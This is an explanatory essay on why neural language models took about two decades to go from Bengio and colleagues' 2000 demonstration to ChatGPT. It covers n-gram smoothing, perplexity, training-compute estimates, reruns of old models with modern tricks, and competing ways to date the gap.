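# Long gaps between the invention and the impact of AI techniques, and what they imply for forecasting

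## What is being measured when we say an idea took decades to pay off?

Several of the techniques behind modern artificial intelligence are much older than their success, and neural language models are the leading example. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. In 2000, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, by Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, showed that a language model running on a neural network predicted text much better than the standard method of the time. A fuller journal version followed in 2003. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design that today's large language models use. OpenAI released GPT-3, a very large Transformer, in 2020, and ChatGPT, which introduced most people to this technology, in November 2022. By these dates, it took 22 years to get from a clear experimental success to wide public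 awareness. But the length of the gap depends on which events are chosen as its start and end, and the possible choices give figures that differ by decades.

### Some basic terms

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* explains that the connections between units have weights, which determine how information flows from one layer to the next. Training sets these weights by adjusting them, example by example, until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. A neural language model takes the preceding words as numbers and outputs the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next.

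In 2000, the language models to beat were based on counting word sequences. A trigram model, for example, predicts the next word using only the previous two. It estimates each candidate's probability from how often that word followed the pair in a large body of text, with some adjustment ("smoothing") for sequences that never appeared.

Researchers compare the two kinds of model by perplexity, which measures a model's error on text it has not seen before. Lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define it as one over the probability that the model gives to the whole test text, corrected for length by taking the Nth root when the text has N words:

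perplexity = (1 / P(text))^(1/N)

Their example is a language with three words: red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3, because it is in effect choosing among three equally likely words. Now take a model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On the text "red red red red blue" its perplexity is 1.89. The language still has three words, but most of the time the next one is easy to guess. On a real collection of about a million words of English, Bengio and colleagues got 258 for their best neural system and 348 for the smoothed trigram. (Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, so it makes no sense to set that 258 beside a figure for a modern system.)

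Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The journal version of *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gives enough detail for a rough count. Their network for news text needed about 12 million operations per training word, and they made five passes through 14 million words, for a total of roughly 8 × 10^14 operations. The current convention also counts the operations used to adjust the weights, which would make the total several times larger.

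Finally, a complement is something else a technique needs before it pays off, such as faster chips, more data, a training trick or a market. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, lists older examples in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (The Roots of Progress). Aeroplanes needed the internal combustion engine, and skyscrapers needed cheap steel girders.

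### Three places where an idea can wait

The interval from possible to invented, when everything an invention requires exists but nobody has made it yet, can be long. Wheels and suitcases both existed long before the two-wheeled suitcase, which Lemire's *A short history of technology* dates to 1987.

Other ideas don't work well enough to use when they first appear. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but his unstable mould secretion could not have cured anyone, and nobody could produce it in quantity. *Despite The Hype, Innovation Isn’t Getting Any Faster. Here’s Why* (Satell, 2026) says medicine largely ignored the finding for over a decade, until Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's team took it up and, with American laboratories, made it into a treatment. Penicillin went on sale in 1945. A technique's technical dormancy is the time between its first working demonstration and the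 point where it becomes the best practical choice for an important task.

Another gap, the diffusion lag, is the time between when a technology becomes practical and when it is widely used or has a measurable economic effect. The operating system Linux, which was free to copy from the start, dates from 1991. The roboticist Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years. But Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Linux now runs most of the servers behind the internet and billions of phones.

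Brooks himself divides the timeline differently. He allows ten to twenty years, and often much longer, for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, then another twenty or more for deployment at scale, even for software. He estimates that reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of continuous deployment, and gives domestic electrification as one example. He also includes the hype cycle, which runs independently of these stages. These are a practitioner's impressions, supported by examples rather than a sample. Still, separating wide use from economic effect is an improvement, because people can use a technology widely for years before economists can detect its effect in output figures.

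His account of self-driving cars also shows how hard it can be to tell where one interval ends and the next begins. He saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By the time of his essay, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the city's ordinary cars, and the one he took dropped him in the wrong place. Nearly four decades after 1987, people could reasonably disagree about whether dormancy ended some years ago or is only now ending.

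### How long do inventions wait to be invented?

The writer Brian Potter has tried to measure systematically how long inventions take to appear once they are possible. He used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier, and he has posted the full prompt and output for every case. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarizes his finding that useful technologies tend to appear fairly soon after they become possible. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio. Such engines existed from about 1880, so the earliest feasible date for flight was the late 1880s, only about fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A few inventions came very late, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. The Jacquard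 loom and canning also came well after they were possible.

How much to trust this depends on the "earliest feasible date", which is a judgement about what could have happened but didn't. In another Roots of Progress essay, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Crawford argues that anyone who calls an invention late has to check every part, material and manufacturing process first, and he gives a mistake of his own as an example. He had described the earliest proto-bicycle as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, but a reader pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which are much newer and may have been essential. Naval flag signals similarly depended on the telescope, which a sailor needs to read a flag on a distant ship, so their arrival at the end of the 1700s is less late than it seems.

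Oversights of this kind make inventions look later than they were, so the long gaps on Potter's list are less reliable than the short ones. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by treating a component that inventors happened to use as one they needed. Crawford is confident that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907, but unsure whether it also had to wait for more reliable tubes. Claude learned from accounts of how inventions actually happened, so it could plausibly have made this second kind of mistake.

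The finding doesn't explain why language models took so long to have an impact. People invented neural language models early, and the delay came afterwards. Even if inventors are prompt, their inventions can go unused for decades.

### A prototype is not yet an invention

Crawford would object to the word "invented" in the last paragraph. He calls a device that is too weak, expensive or unreliable for real use a demo or a prototype, and he thinks inventing something means making a practical version of it. He therefore considers the phrase "the first practical light bulb" redundant. Earlier light bulbs had costly platinum filaments or burned out quickly, so by that definition Edison's laboratory invented the light bulb. The Harvard Mark I could calculate automatically before ENIAC, the electronic machine that Eckert and Mauchly completed in 1945. But ENIAC was about 600 times faster at division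 and over 2,000 times faster at multiplication, a large enough difference to make it a different kind of machine, and it started the computer industry.

The neural language model of 2000 was a prototype by this test. It had better perplexity than the models it was compared with, but Jurafsky and Martin caution that better perplexity does not guarantee better speech recognition or translation. Bengio and colleagues left it to future research to find out whether the model was useful for those tasks. It was also slow to train. In the 2003 paper, five passes over the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors.

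The choice of word matters because it changes when the wait begins. Crawford starts counting only when an invention is both technically possible and something people would buy at a feasible price, so years spent waiting for a complement don't count. By that measure, a wait of many years is normal for a recent invention, as is a wait of several decades for one from the 18th or 19th century. He says he cannot immediately think of a gap that his model fails to explain. One reader replied that the model is hard to falsify if any delay can be attributed to social context. That seems right, at least where nobody has named the missing complement in advance.

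A historian asking whether people were slow to seize an opportunity should use Crawford's clock. A forecaster has to work with what is visible at the time, which is the prototype. In 2000 anyone could read that a neural network had beaten the trigram, but no one could tell when such networks would become cheap and good enough to use. Technical dormancy therefore has to start at the demonstration and include the wait for complements.

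### Choosing the dates

Even with the terms settled, the start and end dates are open to argument. Bengio and colleagues say that neural networks for language were not their idea and cite Miikkulainen and Dyer (1991), though that work was about learning the role of words in a sentence, not the statistics of word sequences. The win over the trigram dates from 2000, as does an independent proposal by Xu and Rudnicky for a much more limited network that saw one word at a time. Some histories, including Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* (2025), start with the 2003 journal paper. Anyone who thinks the Transformer was the real invention will start in 2017. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) puts the Transformer at the end of a line that runs from simple feed-forward networks through recurrent ones, which read a text word by word.

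The end of the gap is no easier to date. Minneker (2026), in *Neural Networks*, puts the deep learning revolution in 2012, when neural networks displaced older methods of labelling images. That was an awakening, the point at which a dormant technique starts to be widely used, but it happened in vision. For language, one candidate is 2018, when Google and OpenAI each introduced a language model based on the Transformer, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). *Applications of Large Language Model Reasoning in Feature Generation* (2025) reports that Google's model, BERT, was powering nearly all English-language Google searches within 18 months. The same paper dates BERT to 2019, a year late, so even published release dates can be unreliable. The end date could also be 2020, if we choose GPT-3, or 2022, if we choose ChatGPT.

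| Years from | to 2012 (deep learning in vision) | to 2018 (first Transformer language models) | to 2020 (GPT-3) | to 2022 (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 (early neural work on language) | 21 | 27 | 29 | 31 |
| 2000 (win over the trigram) | 12 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 2003 (journal paper) | 9 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| 2017 (Transformer) | none | 1 | 3 | 5 |

So the same history yields a gap of one year or of 31. It can also yield longer gaps. Brooks describes neural networks as sixty years in the making, which fits a count from 1960, when the artificial neuron took its modern form. He also mentions the first mathematical neuron, which dates from 1943, nearly eighty years before ChatGPT.

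Starting the count in 2017, with the Transformer, nearly removes the puzzle, but that is fair only if earlier models were not real ancestors of ChatGPT. Crawford's example of a false ancestor is Hero's engine, a steam-driven toy from antiquity. It was a small turbine with far too little torque for useful work, and the piston engines of the 18th century did not derive from it. The neural model of 2000 is much more closely related to ChatGPT. It already learned a list of numbers to represent each word, and it did so by predicting the next word, which is still how large language models learn most of what they know about language. The Transformer replaced the network between the word representations and the prediction. That is more like the step from Newcomen's steam engine to Watt's, where a better design made an existing kind of machine far more useful, and Crawford considers the fifty-odd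 years between those two engines an ordinary gap.

If that is right, dormancy began in 2000 and ended when a neural language model became the best practical choice for an important task. The end date depends on whether that task is speech recognition, translation or web search. Search puts it no later than about 2020. The familiar figure of 22 years therefore includes at least two years when the technique was already practical and only spreading, and more if it became the best choice for translation or speech recognition earlier.

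## What happened to neural language models between 2000 and 2022?

For their first decade, neural language models competed with counting word sequences, a method that needed far less computation. Counting had flaws that gave Bengio and colleagues good reason to look for a replacement, but it worked well enough that most people kept using it.

### Counting word sequences

The trigram model belongs to a family called n-gram models, which are tables of how often each sequence of n words occurs in a training text. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, illustrates the basic difficulty with the phrase "party on Tuesday". Suppose the training text contains "party on" 20 times, but never with "Tuesday" after it. Dividing one count by the other gives

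P(Tuesday | party on) = 0 / 20 = 0

A speech recognizer that relied on this estimate could never transcribe the phrase, however clearly somebody said it.

Smoothing moves a little probability from the sequences that occurred to those that did not. The better methods give more of it to the more plausible sequences. "Francisco" is a fairly common word, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is an unlikely continuation of "on". Kneser-Ney smoothing, which outperformed the other methods Goodman compared, therefore ranks unseen continuations by how many different words they have followed, not by how often they occur. "Tuesday" follows many different words, so it gets a larger share than "Francisco".

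Even with good smoothing, the table can use only a short context. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 different ten-word sequences, and any text contains only a tiny fraction of them. Goodman tried sequences of up to 20 words and found that performance levelled off at between five and seven. The table also treats every word as an unrelated symbol. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, counting "The cat is walking in the bedroom" barely improves a model's estimate for "A dog was running in a room". Some researchers sorted words into classes, so that counts for "Monday" could help with "Tuesday". This helped, but classes captured the similarities between words only crudely.

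### The neural model, step by step

Bengio and colleagues replaced the table with a smooth function, so that similar words lead to similar predictions. With the sizes they used for news text in 2003, it works like this:

1. Each of the 17,964 words in the vocabulary has its own list of 100 numbers, called a word vector. The numbers are random at the start.
2. To predict the next word, the program looks up the vectors of the previous five words and joins them end to end (concatenation). The result, x, is a list of 500 numbers.
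3. A hidden layer of 60 units computes 60 different weighted sums of those numbers and squeezes each into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function.
4. An output layer computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, using the hidden units and also x itself: y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx). The capital letters are tables of weights, and b and d are constants that training also sets.
5. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that are positive and add up to one: P(word i) = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j).

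Training compares these probabilities with the word that came next, then slightly changes all the weights and the word vectors to make that word more probable. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar surroundings, so their vectors end up close together, and training on a sentence about a cat then makes many sentences about dogs more probable.

An experiment in the 2000 paper shows how much the network gained from learning its word vectors. When Bengio and colleagues fixed the vectors in advance, using statistics on which words occur in similar contexts, the network had a perplexity of 345.8 on the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of English texts. This was hardly better than the smoothed trigram's 348. When the network learned the vectors along with its other parameters, perplexity fell to 265.

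The 2003 paper added stronger n-gram models to the comparison:

| Model | Brown corpus (800,000 training words) | AP News (14 million training words) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed trigram | 336 | 132 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 321 | 117 |
| Best n-gram with word classes | 312 | no improvement |
| Best neural network alone | 268 | not reported |
| Best neural network mixed with a trigram | 252 | 109 |

The network's headline perplexities, 252 and 109, both come from mixing its predictions with those of a trigram model. On the Brown corpus, the network also beat the n-gram models without this mixing. Extending the context from two preceding words to four lowered the network's perplexity from 293 to 279, but lowered the Kneser-Ney model's only from 323 to 321.

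But the neural network's lead over the best n-gram model was 19% on the small corpus and only 7% on the larger one. More training might have widened the second lead, because the network had made only five passes over the news text and showed no sign of overfitting when training stopped. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether neural networks help mainly when data is scarce.

Goodman, of Microsoft Research, had already checked the 2000 result using the same data. His trigram with Kneser-Ney smoothing scored 316, compared with 348 for the original trigram, so part of the neural network's margin came from a weak baseline. He then combined every n-gram technique he thought would help, using only the previous four words, and reached 254.6, compared with 258 for the best neural system. He called that difference meaningless and said the neural results "really are very good", since the network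 had been mixed with the weaker trigram. The network of 2000 therefore clearly beat the standard method but only tied with the best count-based system an expert could build.

Goodman called neural networks "a very promising area of research", though he was at least as enthusiastic about models that parse each sentence into its grammatical structure. Rosenfeld (2004), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, a review first published in 2000, argued for using Bayesian methods to combine linguistic theory with data. Bengio and colleagues wanted faster training, corpora of hundreds of millions of words and recurrent networks that could take in a whole paragraph. They hoped to improve speech recognition, translation and information retrieval. None of these researchers suggested that a program might answer questions or write essays by predicting the next word.

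### Training compute in 2003 and 2020

The rough figure of 8 × 10^14 operations for the news model leaves out the work of adjusting the weights, and it treats a multiply-add (a multiplication followed by an addition) as one operation. A fuller count starts with the output layer, which does nearly all the work. Each of the 17,964 words there needs a weighted sum over 500 inputs and 60 hidden units, plus a constant:

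17,964 × (500 + 60 + 1) ≈ 10.1 million multiply-adds per word of text

The hidden layer adds only 30,000. A multiply-add is two operations, and the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 10.1 million × 2 × 3, or about 61 million operations per word. The network processed 70 million words in all:

61 million × 70 million ≈ 4 × 10^15 FLOP

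OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, about 75 million times as much as the news model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, roughly 15,000 times the news model's 12 million, and it processed over 4,000 times as much text. Training GPT-3 on Bengio and colleagues' 40 processors, at the speed they achieved, would have taken about four million years.

That speed was low even for the time. Three weeks on 40 processors works out to 58 million operations per second for each processor, on chips that ran at 1.2 billion cycles per second. Bengio and colleagues said access to memory was a limiting factor. In 2021, researchers rebuilt the 2003 model with modern resources to test how much of the later progress came from compute alone.

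### A useful component, 2002 to 2012

Speech researchers took up the idea almost at once. Schwenk and Gauvain began applying it in *Connectionist language modeling for large vocabulary continuous speech recognition* (2002), before the journal version of Bengio's paper was out. In *Neural network language models for conversational speech recognition* (2004), they noted "increasing interest" in such models and recommended them for tasks with very little suitable training text, such as spontaneous conversation.

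Schwenk and Gauvain (2005), in *Training Neural Network Language Models On Very Large Corpora*, then tested the idea where data was plentiful, adding a neural model to a recognizer that transcribed French broadcast news in real time. An n-gram model produced possible transcriptions, and the network rescored them. To save time, they used the network only for the 8,192 most frequent words and the n-gram model for the rest. The recognizer's word error rate fell from 14.24% to 13.61%, and the network used less than 5% of the available processing time.

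Training was the harder part. Schwenk and Gauvain estimated that a single pass over their 508 million words of newspaper text would take more than 12 days, so they trained on a fresh random sample in each pass. They knew that n-gram models did very well with large amounts of data, and wrote that it was "not clear" whether newer approaches would still help there. In their experiment, the neural model removed about 4% of the errors.

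Brants and colleagues at Google took the opposite route in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), building n-gram tables from up to two trillion words of text. That was over 100,000 times as much as the AP News corpus, and more than any neural network of the time could have processed. Their smoothing rule was so crude that they named it Stupid Backoff. If a sequence was missing from the table, the rule dropped its earliest word and multiplied the score by 0.4. Translations kept improving as the tables grew. A "large language model" in 2007 was a table of counts, which anyone with enough computers could improve by adding text.

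Neural models still helped when added to large n-gram systems. In *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, Schwenk and Koehn (2008) used a neural model to re-rank candidate translations and gained over two points of BLEU. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

In 2010 Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues removed the fixed window in *Recurrent neural network based language model*. At each word, their network takes as input the current word and a copy of its hidden layer from the previous step, so information from earlier words can persist indefinitely. In a test on *Wall Street Journal* speech, the best n-gram model trained on the same 6.4 million words had a perplexity of 221 and a word error rate of 13.5%. Combining it with three recurrent networks lowered these to 121 and 11.1%. On recordings of meetings, networks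 trained on 5.4 million well-chosen words improved a speech recognizer whose n-gram model was trained on more than 1.3 billion.

These results also went against the advice of 2004. Adding a recurrent network cut perplexity by 19% with 200,000 words of training text, and by 29% with 6.4 million words and a larger network, so the advantage grew with the data.

Mikolov and colleagues knew they were arguing against the mainstream. They complained that "popular belief says that more data is all we need" and that practitioners rarely used advanced language models. They also overstated Goodman's result, citing him as having shown that the neural model beat mixtures of other techniques. They predicted that a model would have to keep learning as it was used to "really learn language". That prediction has not held for ChatGPT, since the model behind it kept its weights fixed while people used it.

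By 2012, specialists knew that neural models were better. In *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, Mnih and Teh (2012) wrote that these models "now routinely outperform" n-grams but were far less widely used because of their "notoriously long training times", which ran to weeks even for a moderate amount of text. Training was slow because the softmax needs a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step. Mnih and Teh instead trained the network to distinguish the real next word from 25 words drawn at random. On a standard corpus, this cut training time from 21 hours to 1.5 with no loss of quality.

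In June of that year, researchers met in Montréal for a workshop titled *Will We Ever Really Replace the N-gram Model?* In their introduction, Ramabhadran, Khudanpur and Arisoy (2012) described n-grams as "still very much the state-of-the-art" and attributed this to their simplicity and good performance. Khudanpur had co-written the 2010 paper claiming that neural models were superior. At the workshop, Le, Allauzen and Yvon reported the "vexing conclusion", after two decades of work, that n-grams were very hard to improve upon, then presented neural models that outperformed them.

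The apparent contradiction comes from two standards of success. A benchmark ranks the better model first, even if it takes weeks to train. Someone building a product also has to retrain the model, run it quickly and cover a large vocabulary, so cutting the word error rate by half a percentage point may not be worth the extra work.

### Word vectors and translation, 2013 to 2016

Mikolov, by then at Google, applied the idea in his word2vec programs of 2013, which learned only the word vectors and not a complete language model. The better-known version uses a word's vector to predict the words around it through a simple product of vectors, with no hidden layer. As Gundersen explains, shortcuts also replaced the full softmax, so each prediction over a vocabulary of a million words required about 20 calculations instead of a million.

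Training on this scale produced vectors with a surprising regularity. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Other researchers could download such vectors and use them in their own systems without training a language model. Collobert and Weston had already shown in 2008 that a neural language model could help with other language tasks, but word2vec made this possible with little computation.

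Full language models were advancing too. Ordinary recurrent networks have trouble learning connections between distant words, because the training signal tends to fade as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, avoids much of this fading with a memory cell and gates that control what enters and leaves it. It dates from 1997, but *A Survey on Neural Network Language Models* (2019) traces its use in language modelling to 2012. By 2013, according to *Comparison of Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (Sundermeyer, Oparin and colleagues), language modelling research for speech recognition increasingly focused on neural networks. At the end of that year, Chelba, Mikolov, Brants and colleagues published *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, a shared test with nearly a billion words of training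 text. Brants had previously led Google's work on giant n-gram tables.

Earlier translation systems used neural language models to score candidate translations produced by another program. In 2013 and 2014, several groups instead built translators from two neural networks. An encoder turns the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to write the translation one word at a time. The decoder is a neural language model with the source sentence as an extra input.

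In 2015, researchers disagreed about how much deep learning would change language processing. Christopher Manning, then president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, collected several of their opinions in an essay that Nautilus reprinted as *Last Words* (2017). Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, had compared language processing to a rabbit in the headlights, "waiting to be flattened" by deep learning. Yann LeCun of Facebook called language understanding the next big step. Michael Jordan, another leading machine learning researcher, was less convinced by the results in language than in vision.

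Manning agreed with Jordan that deep learning had cut errors dramatically in speech and image recognition but had made only modest gains in higher-level language tasks. Those gains came mostly from word vectors, and he thought they "could easily" remain modest. He saw promise in neural translation, and he considered long n-grams "conceptually bankrupt".

In 2016 Google began to replace the statistical system behind Google Translate with LSTM networks, which put a neural language model in one of the most widely used language products in the world. Google's researchers reported that the new system made about 60% fewer errors on average in human evaluations of simple sentences. In 2019, Shareghi, Gerz and colleagues complained in *Show Some Love to Your n-grams* that researchers were neglecting to compare neural models with recent n-gram methods.

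### From translation to ChatGPT, 2017 to 2022

The Transformer came out of the same work on translation. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence. Their network turns each word's representation into a weighted mixture of the representations of other words in the text, and it computes the weights, called attention, from the words themselves. A recurrent network has to process a text in order, but a Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight such chips and beat the previous best English–German result by over two BLEU points. The paper ends with plans to try attention on other tasks, including ones involving images, audio and video.

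Meanwhile, other researchers were training language models and then adapting them to other tasks. Dai and Le at Google had tried this in 2015. In early 2018, Howard and Ruder published ULMFiT, a reliable method for doing it. They trained an LSTM to predict the next word in about 100 million words of Wikipedia, then in text from the target field, and finally trained it to classify documents. With 100 labelled examples, it could match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. Ruder compared the moment to the breakthrough in computer vision and expected pretrained language models to become as common as pretrained image networks.

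In June 2018, OpenAI used a similar method to train its first GPT, a Transformer with 117 million weights, on about 7,000 unpublished books. After further training on each task, it set records on nine of the twelve tasks tested. Its 2019 successor, GPT-2, could attempt some tasks with no further training. For example, if a user added "TL;DR:" after an article, the most likely continuation was a summary. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, so at least some people already expected fluent machine-written text to have wide effects.

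In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could often perform a task after being given a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. But its developers warned that making such models larger might eventually reach the limits of what next-word prediction can teach. Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, wrote that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much".

GPT-3 was also awkward to use because it continued a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning addressed this by training models further on requests paired with good responses. Google researchers used the term in 2021 for training on a large collection of existing tasks phrased as instructions. In early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people write example answers and rank the system's outputs, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers they preferred. Evaluators preferred the answers of a tuned model with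 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many. Tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat page that used a model tuned in this way, and called it a research preview. It had a million users within five days, and members of the team later told *MIT Technology Review* that its popularity had surprised them.

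### Was the idea dormant?

People were using neural language models during this period, so "dormant" is the wrong word. Schwenk and his colleagues alone published on them in 2002, 2004, 2005 and 2008. In June 2012, LINGUIST List's *Soft* announced a major new version of a toolkit for using them in translation. Wider adoption came later, and for uses that nobody had demonstrated in 2003. The table below lists these uses separately, with approximate dates. Its right-hand column is a matter of judgement.

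| What the neural language model does | Early working example | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Scores candidates from a speech recognizer or translator | 2002 | mid-2010s |
| Supplies word vectors to other programs | 2008 | about 2014 |
| Writes the translation itself | 2013 | 2016 |
| Serves as the starting point for training on other tasks | 2015 | 2018–2019 |
| Carries out tasks that a user describes in words | 2019 | 2022 |

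The use that Bengio and colleagues had in mind took the longest to catch on, more than a decade. They had also listed "possibly using" the word vectors as an idea for future work. Each later use caught on within about four years of an early example, and by then researchers had faster hardware and better training methods.

Gundersen puts the delay at roughly a decade, which fits if the end point is word2vec. The French recognizer of 2005 only weakly supports an even shorter dormancy. It was more accurate with a neural model and still ran in real time, but it needed an n-gram model to propose transcriptions and handle rarer words, and in 2012 Mnih and Teh still found n-grams far more widely used. Google's switch in 2016 is a firmer end point, because a neural network then replaced the older method in an important task. Measured to that date, technical dormancy lasted 16 years.

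The six years between Google Translate's neural network in 2016 and ChatGPT in 2022 were only partly a delay in the spread of existing technology. To build a general assistant, researchers still had to develop techniques that did not exist in 2016, including the Transformer, large-scale pretraining and instruction tuning.

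## Was the missing piece computing power, data or further ideas?

The neural language model of 2003 ran on slow processors, learned from little text and had a very simple design. Any of these could have delayed its impact. Researchers can partly separate their effects by rerunning an old method with modern computing power and data.

### The 2003 model with modern means

In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) trained Bengio and colleagues' model on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia, first in its original design and then with much wider layers. They also rebuilt it with training tricks from the 2010s and trained a Transformer on the same text for comparison.

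| Version | Weights | Perplexity | Share of the total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 32 million | 216 | – |
| Original design, wider layers | 221 million | 128.2 | 24% |
| Rebuilt model, 1 layer | 123 million | 52.8 | 41% |
| Rebuilt model, 16 layers | 148 million | 31.7 | 24% |
| Transformer | 148 million | 25.0 | 11% |

The last column divides up the fall from 216 to 25.0 on a logarithmic scale, where every halving of perplexity counts the same. (Making the changes in a different order would give different shares.)

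Enlarging the old design helped, but not very much. With seven times as many weights, it still had a perplexity of 128, while the rebuilt one-layer model reached 53 with far fewer weights. Part of that difference comes from context, because the rebuilt model uses the preceding 15 words instead of five, plus a rough summary of the text before them. Much of the rest comes from better training.

Two of the tricks mattered most, and one was the residual connection. An ordinary layer replaces its input x with some function of it, f(x). A layer with a residual connection passes on x + f(x), so it only has to learn a correction to x. The addition also gives the training signal a direct route back through the network, which makes it less likely to fade from layer to layer.

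The other trick, the Adam optimizer, changes how far each weight moves at each step. Plain gradient descent calculates how steeply the error changes with each weight and multiplies every slope by the same step size. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's recent slopes and divides it by their typical size, so a weight whose slopes are always small still moves at a useful speed.

The 16-layer model depended on both residual connections and Adam. Its perplexity was 660 without residual connections and 418.5 with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. These figures may overstate what each technique contributes, because a system tuned around Adam is likely to do badly without it. Both are still much worse than the small original model's 216. Someone in 2003 with a far faster computer who stacked up 16 layers without these techniques would probably have concluded that depth was a mistake.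 The papers that Sun and Iyyer cite for Adam and residual connections date from 2015 and 2016.

The Transformer's 11% share understates the importance of attention. With fewer than 20 words of context, a version of the rebuilt 2003 model without its summary of earlier text beat the Transformer. But Sun and Iyyer also used LAMBADA, a test in which the right word is predictable only from text further back. The Transformer got over 30% of these words right, and the rebuilt model got less than 1%. A chat assistant constantly has to use what a person wrote several paragraphs earlier, so better training and faster chips would not have turned the 2003 design into ChatGPT.

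A full Transformer may not have been necessary, though. Stephen Merity, in *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), gave a recurrent network a single attention mechanism. According to *Language Modeling on One GPU*, the network nearly matched the best results of the time after less than a day's training on one graphics chip. It is unclear whether it would have kept up at GPT-3's size, since designs can differ in how fast they improve with training compute.

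### Two reruns with handwritten digits

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues published a network that read handwritten zip codes. It had only 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022). The original took three days to train on a workstation, while his copy took 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images have apparently disappeared, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection, MNIST, to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

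He then added modern techniques while keeping the network the same size. A more suitable measure of error and a variant of Adam cut the mistakes to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, for variety, reduced them to 43. Finally, he reduced them to 32 with simpler units and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. All this needed about four times as much training, which would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Ideas alone could therefore have removed about 60% of the mistakes on a machine LeCun already had.

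More data helped too. Trained on seven times as many images, the network made 54 mistakes without the new tricks and 24 with them. Karpathy had by then run out of easy improvements. He thought that in 1989 he would have needed a bigger computer to go further.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues kept the old training method and added computing power. Their best network had five hidden layers, 12.11 million weights and no special structure for handling images. It got 0.35% of the MNIST test digits wrong, slightly better than the previous records of 0.39% and 0.40%, which came from more complicated methods. Training took 114.5 hours on a computer with a gaming graphics card. It would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor, which was about 40 times slower. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress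 "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 16-layer language model that failed without its tricks. But recognizing digits is easier. There are only ten possible answers, and Cireşan and colleagues could make practically unlimited training data by stretching, rotating and bending the 60,000 images differently for each pass. A slightly bent 5 is still a 5, whereas there is no equally simple way to make new, natural English sentences from old ones.

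To label photographs accurately, researchers needed computing power, data and new ideas. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-labelling contest, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, using 1.2 million labelled photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers could not have experimented with such large networks without units that trained several times faster than the older kind, and they needed dropout to prevent severe overfitting. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls hardware "obviously an incomplete explanation" for the breakthrough, but accepts that cheap computation and data were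 a key condition.

### Modern methods on old machines

A few people have tried the reverse and run a new technique on an old computer. *ATTN/11*, by the programmer dbrll, describes a Transformer that trains on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. It has 1,216 weights and learned to reverse a row of eight digits in five and a half minutes, using less than 32 kilobytes of memory. The Adam optimizer would have tripled the memory needed for the weights, so dbrll used plain gradient descent and set the step sizes by hand. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) also mentions a 1960s IBM machine, on which dbrll estimated that an early version of the program might have needed a week.

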